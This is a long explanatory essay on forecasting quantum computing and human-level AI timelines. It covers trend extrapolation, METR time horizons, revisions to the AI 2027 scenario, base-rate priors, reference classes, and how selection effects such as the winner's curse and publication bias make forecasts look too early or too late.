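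Forecasters who ignore better algorithms will tend to predict dates that are too late, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. But assuming that the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 will keep falling at its past rate would be just as risky. That number halved about every 1.3 years from 2012 to 2025, but it can't fall below the number of logical qubits, and Gidney's design uses only about 1,400 of those.

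### Trends borrowed from company plans

Some extrapolations start from what companies say they will build. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) takes the qubit numbers in three companies' roadmaps, extends them exponentially beyond the last planned machine, and divides by the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. By this method, IBM would have a machine that could break RSA-2048 in 2034, IonQ in 2033, and QuEra, which builds computers from neutral atoms, in 2028.

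Mejia and colleagues suspected that many of the roadmaps were too optimistic, especially QuEra's. They found that changing their assumptions about the speed of quantum computers had fairly little effect on their RSA-2048 dates, because an ordinary computer has almost no chance of factoring such a number anyway. The dates depend most on the number of qubits, which comes straight from the roadmap.

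The calculation also relies on planning in a second way. IBM had about 400 physical qubits per logical qubit in 2023 and planned to have 50 in 2033. Mejia and colleagues used these figures to estimate how fast the ratio would improve, then applied the same rate to IonQ and QuEra, which had published nothing comparable. Their starting ratios for 2025 were 264 for IBM, 100 for QuEra and 32 for IonQ. Gidney's design, which assumes a less connected machine, needs between 430 and 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit.

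Any planning fallacy in the roadmaps therefore carries over into these dates. The calculator is still useful for finding out what a roadmap commits its company to, and it lets users replace the roadmap with their own numbers.

### How long a task AI can finish

AI has no counterpart to the number of qubits, so METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success fell as tasks got longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve shows a 50% chance of success.

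Task length is measured by how long a person takes, not how long the AI runs. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when it reached about 50 minutes. Among models from 2024 onward, it doubled about every four months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 7.6 doublings from 50 minutes. A model would reach that horizon in the summer of 2029 at the slower rate and in the fall of 2027 at the faster rate. As with the quantum data, the predicted date depends heavily on where the forecaster starts the trend line.

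So far the faster rate has given more accurate forecasts. The slower one implies a horizon of about seven hours in December 2026, but AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A 50% success rate is not good enough for most jobs. METR found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long, so reaching a given length at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. The tasks were also well specified and easy to score, unlike much of what people do at work. Even if the trend is correct, it can give the wrong date for human-level AI, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough.

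Progress may have sped up again. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If the horizon was doubling every four months in the earlier period, it would double every two months at twice that pace.

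METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, which makes its estimate better evidence than an outsider's guess. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate. The estimate also covers one company over a short period. A forecaster who extends the new pace for five years assumes much more than METR did.

### The revisions to "AI 2027"

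In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It combined trends like METR's with guesses about how much AI would speed up its own development. Many readers took the title as a prediction.

The AI 2027 timeline was closer to one plausible path than to a median forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that their medians were already later by the time they published. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that one author's median for AI that outperforms top human experts was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November.

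The July change came partly from corrections to their model and partly from evidence, soon out of date, that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

By January 2026 the group expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. But three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

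In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen three to ten months late. That error is small compared with those in the developers' targets, but the scenario's most dramatic events are still to come. They depend on a rapid acceleration, so a constant 70–90% pace may not predict when they would happen.

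These forecasters weren't building an AI themselves, and they moved their dates both earlier and later as evidence came in, rather than repeatedly in one direction, which would have suggested slow updating. Such forecasts are still unstable, and one median moved by more than a year in three months. The forecasters also changed which milestone they were forecasting, and they now assume that developers will move as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, a later arrival wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

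Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have also moved earlier, and thought that this agreement strengthened the signal. It probably does so only a little, because forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new AI models, so the three methods are not independent. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose probabilities are reliable.

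### Forecasting from the failures so far

All of these methods use evidence about the technology itself. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left out nearly all of that evidence. His *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) estimates how likely human-level AI would seem to someone who knew only when research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it hadn't succeeded yet. Human-level AI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person.

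Davidson treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He first chose *f*, the probability that the very first trial would succeed. Every failure makes a high chance of success less believable, so the estimate falls with time. After *n* failures, the probability of success on the next trial is:

1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*f*)

The probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

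*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

If *f* is 1/2, the first formula becomes 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events such as the sun failing to rise. Davidson thought 1/2 was absurdly high for the first year of an ambitious research program. He looked at how often other ambitious research had succeeded, including work on famous mathematical conjectures, and chose about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

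He counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success by 2036 was 16 ÷ (64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. He also tried counting trials by the growth in researchers or computing power instead of by years. Computing power was growing so fast that the next 16 years contained many more trials, which raised the probability. Overall, he estimated 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

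The table applies the simplest version, with one trial a year, to the ten years from the end of 2026. The last column counts trials from 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's AI, took off.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

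These probabilities are inadequate as forecasts on their own because they ignore everything AI has learned to do. Davidson meant them as a starting point, to be updated with that evidence, but the choice of starting point still affects the final probability. If a forecaster decides that today's AI is 20 times as likely to exist in a world where human-level AI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't, the probability counting from 1956 rises from 2.6% to 35%. With the same evidence, a starting probability of 0.9% rises to 16%, and one of 12% rises to 74%.

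The method also produces dates that recede. The date for even odds is *n* + 1/*f* − 1 years away. After each year of failure, a year has passed and the remaining wait is a year longer, so the date moves two years later.

### Asking about past progress instead of future dates

Robin Hanson thinks experts know far more about what has happened in their own specialty than about when AI will reach human level. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he described asking AI researchers what percentage of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. The dozen or so who had answered typically said 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

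At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, but researchers asked directly for a date usually give one a few decades away. Hanson's question resembles Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion of asking an expert about the usual overrun instead of the total cost, because both direct the expert to past results rather than a plan.

This extrapolation depends completely on steady progress. A subfield that has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years at the same pace, but about 30 if its pace doubles every decade. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and 10% thought the reverse. Hanson had asked fewer people at an earlier date, and most of them had longer careers.

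An estimate of how far a field has come toward human level, as a percentage, is also nearly impossible to check. Someone working on language in 2012 could not have known whether the remaining distance was a hundred separate problems or mostly one. A single approach, training very large networks on text, then led to major progress in many subfields at once. A steady extrapolation from the previous 20 years would have missed that and given dates for language and mathematics that were far too late.

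### What counts as an outside view

People often call all of these methods "the outside view". Kokotajlo objected to this in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), four years before *AI 2027*. The term originally meant predicting from a reference class, but he had seen people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting claims that sound strange. He complained that people used the prestige of studies on reference classes to support methods that those studies never tested. He recommended naming the specific method instead of using the term.

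Dismissing an early date for human-level AI because it sounds like science fiction counts as taking the outside view only if the person has counted how many predictions that sounded like science fiction came true. Without that count, the dismissal is just an impression of the case at hand, though it may feel like the outside view.

Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation from the qubit records uses only the history of quantum computers, so it is not an outside view in Kahneman and Tversky's sense either. They came closer when they cited a study of 37 other technological trends. About a third of those had at some point jumped well off their previous course, but the chance of a jump in any given year was only about 0.1% per trend. That supports extrapolating over a few years, but it is less reassuring for quantum computers, because a single paper can reduce their estimated requirements twentyfold.

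### Two reference classes, 28 years apart

A proper outside view of fault-tolerant quantum computers compares them with other technologies at the same stage. Willow's result in December 2024 is a reasonable starting point, because it showed that the basic principle works in hardware. The forecaster can then ask how long other projects took to get from that kind of demonstration to the full achievement.

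One sensible reference class for quantum computers is large, well-funded programs, since governments and investors are spending billions on the technology. Another is difficult experimental physics, since quantum computers require exceptionally delicate control of matter.

| Class | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded program | Discovery of nuclear fission, 1938 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 7 |
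| Well-funded program | First person in space, 1961 | Moon landing, 1969 | 8 |
| Well-funded program | First DNA genome (a virus), 1977 | Human genome, 2003 | 26 |
| Experimental physics | First laser cooling, 1978 | Bose–Einstein condensate in a gas, 1995 | 17 |
| Experimental physics | Indirect evidence of gravitational waves, 1979 | Direct detection, 2015 | 36 |
| Experimental physics | Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Fusion ignition in a laboratory, 2022 | 70 |

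The median is 8 years for the reference class of well-funded programs and 36 years for the physics class. Counting from Google's Willow chip in December 2024, these medians give dates of late 2032 and late 2060. IBM's target of 2029 is earlier than both. The surveyed experts give even odds of breaking RSA-2048 by around 2038, which is between the two dates.

These six cases are too few and too famous for a serious forecast, and all of them succeeded. But a longer list wouldn't remove the disagreement, because quantum computing belongs to both classes. When forecasts are poor, most of the gap between the classes remains in the final date after applying Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula. The starting point is also debatable. Someone could justify the later date by comparing Willow only to an early laser-cooling experiment, or a date before 2032 by comparing it to the last test before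 a Moon landing.

The same problem is more extreme for AI. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release because models score so highly on them. Human-level AI could be very close if it is like another benchmark, but if it is like the ambitious research in Davidson's comparison, the chance of getting it by 2036 is a few percent before considering any evidence about today's AI.

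A forecaster can at least choose the reference classes before calculating dates, report the result from each, and explain why one deserves more weight. For the first large fault-tolerant quantum computer or the first human-level AI, the range of dates from the different classes shows the uncertainty better than a single date from one class.

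## How selection can make unbiased predictions look too early

Forecasters can be right on average and still leave a public record in which almost every date is too early. This happens if early dates are more likely than late ones to win funding, get published, or come due before anyone checks the results. This is a selection effect, meaning that the pattern comes from which predictions are counted rather than from how people made them. It is the main alternative to the planning fallacy as an explanation for missed dates, and it doesn't require the forecasters to have reasoned badly.

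### The lowest of five estimates

Suppose five teams bid to build a machine that would take any of them ten years. Their estimates are unbiased, so they would average ten years over many such jobs, with a standard deviation of three years. A customer in a hurry hires the team with the lowest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of five estimates is about 6.5 years on average, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the true time. The team then takes ten years and looks badly over-optimistic, although its estimating method was as good as the other teams'.

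| Teams bidding | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that the winner finishes late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 50% |
| 2 | 8.3 years | 75% |
| 5 | 6.5 years | 97% |
| 10 | 5.4 years | 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.9 years | Almost 100% |

Economists call this the winner's curse, and a 1971 paper described it among oil companies bidding for drilling rights. Harrison and March (1984) studied the same disappointment in decisions generally. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* borrows their term *postdecision surprise* for the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when estimates are unbiased, anyone who picks the option with the best estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed on average.

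The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave the average disappointment for three options with evenly spaced true values. The table applies their figures to three teams whose estimates have a standard deviation of three years.

| True gap between each team and the next | Chance of hiring the fastest team | Average delay |
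|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.6 years |
| 3 years | 73% | 1.6 years |
| 6 years | 92% | 0.6 years |
| 9 years | 98% | 0.2 years |

Their original figures came from a faulty simulation and made the curse look much weaker. For a gap of three years, those figures would have given a delay of only 0.7 years.

Competing teams also share some of their errors, because they read the same papers and buy from the same suppliers. If half the variance in the five teams' errors is shared, the lowest estimate averages about 7.5 years instead of 6.5. The teams may still all be wrong in the same direction, but choosing the lowest bid misleads the customer less.

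The same effect can occur without rival bidders when a company chooses between ways of building a machine. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models rational people who start with different beliefs. Someone who picks the approach that looks most likely to succeed will probably pick one whose chances they have overestimated. The companies building quantum computers from trapped ions, superconducting circuits and light presumably each think their own approach is the most promising, and most of them must be wrong.

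In Van den Steen's model, people also blame their failures on outside events and credit their successes to their own choices. The students in Buehler and colleagues' research explained their late projects in a similar way, though they were describing past work rather than a choice between options.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. They behaved as if they didn't realize that overestimating an option makes people more likely to choose it. This bias differs from wishful thinking because the overestimate helps cause the choice.

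In the winner's curse, the person choosing among the estimates makes the mistake, not the people who produced them. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options are likely to differ, which pulls optimistic estimates back toward the average. Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula does much the same. A customer who can see five estimates of the same job has the simpler option of averaging them. The result would be right on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 years.

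### Overruns without biased estimates

Flyvbjerg had taken a record of mostly overruns as a sign of lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, proved that such a record doesn't imply lying if the estimates influence which projects go ahead. Governments are more likely to build a railway if its planners have underestimated the cost. If the planners have overestimated it, the railway is more likely to go unbuilt, and then nobody finds out that it would have cost less than expected.

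Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated the size of the effect using 461 road and rail projects that Swedish planners had shortlisted for a national plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then had the highest ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced an average cost overrun of about 15% among the selected projects, and a standard deviation of 50% produced an average overrun of about 30%. When they selected only a tenth of the candidates, a standard deviation of 40% produced an overrun of almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

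However, selection would need large prediction errors to have this effect. With 100 of the 461 projects selected, matching the 28% average overrun in Flyvbjerg's first database takes errors of nearly 50%, a lot for roads and railways that engineers have already studied in detail. Some research also found little sign that governments consider benefit-cost ratios when choosing projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that money is always scarce, so predicted costs nearly always matter, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. They accept that some planners may have lied, and their proof refutes Flyvbjerg's argument without showing that his conclusion is false.

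In their model, trying to correct the bias by adding the same percentage to every project's cost doesn't change which projects are chosen, because their ranking stays the same. Requiring a higher ratio of benefits to costs makes the average error larger, because a project then needs a more favorable error to qualify. Adding a percentage is still useful for setting the total budget, and using different percentages for different kinds of project can improve the choice if some kinds are known to overrun more than others.

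Software developers also compete on estimates. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) had software professionals estimate and then complete a set of tasks. He found that selection could explain much of the overrun in working hours. Evidence from real projects was consistent with a substantial selection effect but had other possible explanations. Few of the software providers in the study were aware of the problem, so they probably did not allow for it in their bids.

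Quantum computing start-ups are probably the most exposed to the winner's curse, because they compete for investors and government money partly by promising dates. An investor who backs the earliest of ten promises should expect a delay even if all ten companies are honest. The effect should be weaker for IBM and Google, which can pay for their own machines and would probably have set targets anyway. But selection can still happen inside these companies, because one team's design has to win out over another's before the company announces a date.

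### Who becomes an expert

People who think a technology is coming soon have more reason to spend their careers on it. Suppose students' guesses about when a technology will arrive average 30 years, which happens to be correct, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If only those who expect it within 30 years go into the field, their guesses will average 22 years. The more doubtful students go into other work, where nobody asks them for a forecast.

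AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this effect in a collection of public human-level AI predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had commissioned. AI Impacts separated researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, from other AI researchers. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the medians for predictions made from 2000 onward.

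| Group | Predictions | Median year by which human-level AI is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

This order could arise because optimism draws people toward the work or because people closer to the work know more. AI Impacts concluded that experts' predictions are probably too early by decades, but it acknowledged the second explanation and treated the gaps between the groups as rough upper limits on the bias. The AGI researchers were 18 years more optimistic than the other AI researchers, so on this reasoning selection accounts for at most 18 years of their optimism relative to that group. Some of the gap may also come from the other researchers being too pessimistic.

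Later evidence better supports the explanation that insiders knew more. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, and AI researchers' dates for writing and mathematics were still too late. Selection could have made the researchers more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders even though their dates were too late.

Who is invited to a survey matters more here than how many people reply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked their 2023 survey for participation bias, which occurs when some kinds of researchers are more likely to respond than others. This check is useful, but everyone they invited had already published in AI. Even a 100% response rate would leave out people who considered the field and decided against it because they expected little progress.

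Selection of this kind affects only predictions that depend on personal judgment. An optimist and a pessimist who fit the same line to the same qubit records will get the same date, though they may disagree about whether to trust it.

### Which dates get into print

Even within a field, some people are more likely than others to publish a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten writers with books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The rest have no reason to, since it isn't part of the world they are describing, so someone collecting predictions will record only the early half.

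Collectors can also lose later dates by recording only one side of a disagreement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation, by 2029. The MIRI collection recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil, who said yes, but not as one by Kapor, who said no.

People tend to publish opinions that they think others don't share, which favors very late dates as well as very early ones. But a machine that might arrive in ten years worries and excites readers more than one that might arrive in a hundred, so publishers have more reason to publish early dates.

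To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of similar groups. Three surveys had later dates than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. Three fell within the range of the statements, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at roughly a decade or less. This estimate is rough because it comes from a few mismatched groups, but the difference is small compared with the errors in the most famous early predictions.

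Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed an earlier version of the collection, with 95 predicted dates. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation they considered is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes the predictor's work seem important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

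AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries from the collection and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The median of Armstrong and Sotala's dates stayed at 2030, so careless record keeping did not produce it. It may have depended more on whom the collectors knew, since collectors with different contacts might have found quite different predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for Open Philanthropy, found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

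Muehlhauser also asked whether the famous early optimists were typical of their field, and found that most early publications on AI gave no date for human-level AI. He suggests that skeptics may have had less motivation to write about the subject. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that having to deal with machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky offered some optimistic bets about what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Neither Shannon nor Pierce named a year, so a list of predicted dates would leave them out, while writers still quote Simon's and Minsky's forecasts.

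When researchers are cautious, they may make very few dated predictions. Between 1971 and 1992, the collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser thinks that researchers had learned from the failure of the early forecasts and stopped making them. Commercial AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but he found that the excitement was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. John McCarthy, who had helped organize the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1977 that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a prediction that can't be counted as a failure until 2477.

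A 1972 survey is better evidence of what researchers thought, because its respondents answered a question instead of volunteering a date. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Most respondents therefore expected a longer wait than the twenty years Simon had forecast, although some may have become more cautious since the 1960s.

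The same survey shows that publication can explain only part of the optimism. Journalists and publishers did not choose the respondents, yet nearly six in ten were too optimistic, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2022. Researchers were optimistic, though less extremely than the famous quotations suggest.

Some lists include only failed predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains 44 predictions by 30 people, all with deadlines that had passed by August 2026. It openly describes itself as a list of missed predictions and not a complete census, so it can't show how often predictions fail. The 44 failures would be 88% of 50 dated predictions but less than 9% of 500. The list also counts each missed prediction separately, so someone who renews a failed promise every year can appear several times.

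### Counting before the event

Suppose 60 people predict when some event will happen, each naming a different year from 2011 to 2070, and it happens in 2040. Their predictions average 2040.5, so as a group they are almost exactly right. But someone who checks at the end of 2026 will find that 16 of the predicted years have passed, and that all 16 were too early.

| Checked at the end of | Too early | Exact | Too late | Still open |
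|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2026 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| 2039 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 2040 | 29 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2070 | 29 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

Once the event happens in 2040, an observer can count 29 forecasts as too early, one as exact and 30 as too late, without waiting for the last predicted date in 2070. Before 2040, every forecast has either proved too early or not yet come due, however good the forecasters are.

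The 16 failures in 2026 also look like more evidence than they are, because they all reflect the same fact, that the event hasn't happened yet. If each person's date gets equal weight, the group gave the event a 16 in 60 chance, or 27%, of happening by the end of 2026, so it isn't surprising that it didn't.

Until RSA-2048 is broken or human-level AI arrives, every expired date for either event is a failure. Of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions, 15 had already failed by 2012. These had put AI about as many years ahead as the predictions still open, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent predictors might be making the same mistakes. The similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a twenty-year prediction made in 1960 and one made in 2010 look identical by this measure, even though the second doesn't come due until 2030.

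When forecasters predict many separate events, tallying the errors too soon can make the predictions look too late instead. As with the AI forecasts for mathematics, the only dates still in the future that we already know are wrong are those for events that have already happened.

The remedy is to select forecasts by their due dates and count every one that has come due, whatever the outcome. An early success doesn't count until its due date. This rule removes the distortion that the scoring date causes in developers' targets. Rigetti missed its 2019 target of 128 qubits, for example, and reaching 128 qubits later would still count as a miss.

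### Technologies that are always twenty years away

People have joked for decades that fusion power is always twenty or thirty years away. The joke only works for a technology that hasn't arrived. A computer chess champion once seemed permanently ten years away too, but it stopped being an example when Deep Blue won in 1997.

A large enough set of technologies will produce such cases even if forecasters do nothing wrong. Imagine 100 technologies, each with the same chance of arriving in any given year and an average wait of 20 years. About 37 will still be missing after 20 years, 14 after 40 years, and five after 60. The average remaining wait for a technology that hasn't arrived is always 20 years, so forecasters will have been correctly saying "twenty years" about the last five for six decades. Anyone who studies only those five will conclude that forecasters don't learn from their mistakes,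 even though the forecasts were unbiased.

A fair study would start with an old list of expected technologies and follow all of them, including those now so ordinary that people forget they were once forecast. RAND's well-known long-range forecasting study from 1964 would be a reasonable place to begin. Quantum computers stand out as slow partly because the quicker technologies of the 1980s and 1990s have become products, and people no longer argue about when they will arrive.

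Selection has the opposite effect on lists of AI surprises, making unbiased predictions look too late. Researchers who want to compare models have little use for a test on which every model scores zero, so they tend to choose problems that are nearly within reach. A forecaster who treats a benchmark as a typical hard problem will therefore predict a date that is too late. AI achievements that come twenty years ahead of forecasts also make the news, but a robot's continued failure to fold laundry doesn't. Even someone with unbiased dates for 100 tasks should expect about 50 to be achieved early, enough for a long and impressive list of surprises.

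Part of the contrast between quantum computing and AI may therefore come from the choice of milestones. Forecasters have watched RSA-2048 for years because breaking it is far beyond any existing quantum computer. Many AI milestones are benchmarks that researchers replace once models do well on them. A fairer comparison would match milestones in the two fields by how distant they seemed to experts when the forecasts began.

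The choice of benchmarks can't explain every AI surprise, though. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium Prize problems because mathematicians considered them deep and important, not because computers were close to solving them. AI researchers' predicted date for solving one was still decades too late.

### Where selection can't be the cause

In their thesis study, Buehler and colleagues followed every student they had asked for a predicted finish date. Nobody had hired the students for promising to finish early, and nobody had published only the boldest predictions. The study also lasted long enough for nearly all the students to finish.

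Selection could have happened earlier, when the students chose their thesis topics. If they picked topics that looked quick, Van den Steen's mechanism would have made them too optimistic before the study began. But this can't explain the tutorial experiment, where students were also over-optimistic about a computer exercise they had all been assigned.

The experiments therefore show that people can be over-optimistic even without selection, but not how much of a company's delay comes from that optimism. Optimism and selection can also affect the same date. Engineers at several start-ups may underestimate how long their work will take, and investors may then choose the start-up whose engineers underestimated it most.

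### Which dates need adjusting

A reader who sees a published date of 2033 and knows that such dates usually slip should expect a later date, whatever the cause. But the cause determines which other dates need adjusting, and by how much. Suppose the five teams bidding for the ten-year job give estimates with the typical spread. The table compares two situations. In one, the estimates are right on average, and the machine takes ten years. In the other, all the teams underestimate as much as the thesis students did, and the machine takes 16.4 years.

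| Team's estimate | Correction if only selection operates | Correction if all the teams underestimate too |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 years | +3.5 | +9.9 |
| 8.5 years | +1.5 | +7.9 |
| 10 years | 0 | +6.4 |
| 11.5 years | −1.5 | +4.9 |
| 13.5 years | −3.5 | +2.9 |

If selection is the only cause of the error, the most cautious teams' dates are too late, and multiplying every estimate by 1.6 would make most of them worse. If the planning fallacy also contributes, even the most cautious team's date is too early. A reader who sees only the winning estimate of 6.5 years can't tell which is the case, and also needs to know how many teams were bidding.

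For the other kinds of selection, the right adjustment depends on where a date came from. If early dates are more likely to get into print, dates that people volunteer in books and interviews need moving later, but survey answers don't need this adjustment. If optimists fill the field, survey answers need adjusting too, while a trend fitted to public data does not. If someone has counted the results too soon, there may be nothing wrong with the dates, and the right response is to wait or to score a different set of forecasts.

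Applying every correction would push the dates too late. AI Impacts' estimates for optimistic experts and for publication come largely from the same small collection of statements, so both probably include some of the same years. Someone who moved an expert's published date later by two decades for optimism and another for publication, and then multiplied the wait by 1.6 for the planning fallacy, would correct for some of the same optimism several times.

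### Separating selection from bias

The losing bids would be the most useful data. If the average of all the bids matches how long such jobs take, the estimates were unbiased and selection produced the delays. If the average is also too low, the bidders share a bias. Nobody learns how long the losing teams would have taken, but the winner's time is a fair guide when the teams are about equally capable.

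Selection should also make delays longer when more teams compete. In the ten-year example, the average delay rises from 1.7 years with two bidders to 4.6 years with ten. The planning fallacy gives no reason to expect this difference. But teams might also quote dates they don't believe when competition is tougher, and researchers would need the teams' private estimates to rule that out.

Eliasson and Fosgerau derived a test that needs data only from completed projects. If estimates equal the true payoff plus random error, and selection causes the bias, the overestimates should be largest among the projects that turned out worst. This is because a poor project probably needed an overestimate to win approval, while an unusually good one could have been approved without it. But bad luck during construction would produce a similar pattern, since a flooded tunnel both lowers the payoff and makes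 the original estimate look too optimistic.

DARPA's program for testing quantum computer designs could provide a sample less affected by selection, because companies enter it before anyone knows which of them will succeed. When each company enters, researchers could record both its confidential and its public predicted dates for a fixed milestone. They could then follow every company, including those that drop out. If a company never built the machine, they would treat its completion date as later than every date that had passed, instead of leaving the company out of the average.

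To find out whether optimists are more likely to enter a field, researchers could ask physics and computer science students to predict dates for quantum computers and AI before they choose a specialty, and ask them again ten years later. If the future specialists already gave earlier dates than their classmates, they were optimistic before they became experts. If their dates moved earlier only after they joined the field, they either learned something or came to share their colleagues' hopes, and researchers would eventually be able to tell which by comparing the predictions with the outcomes.
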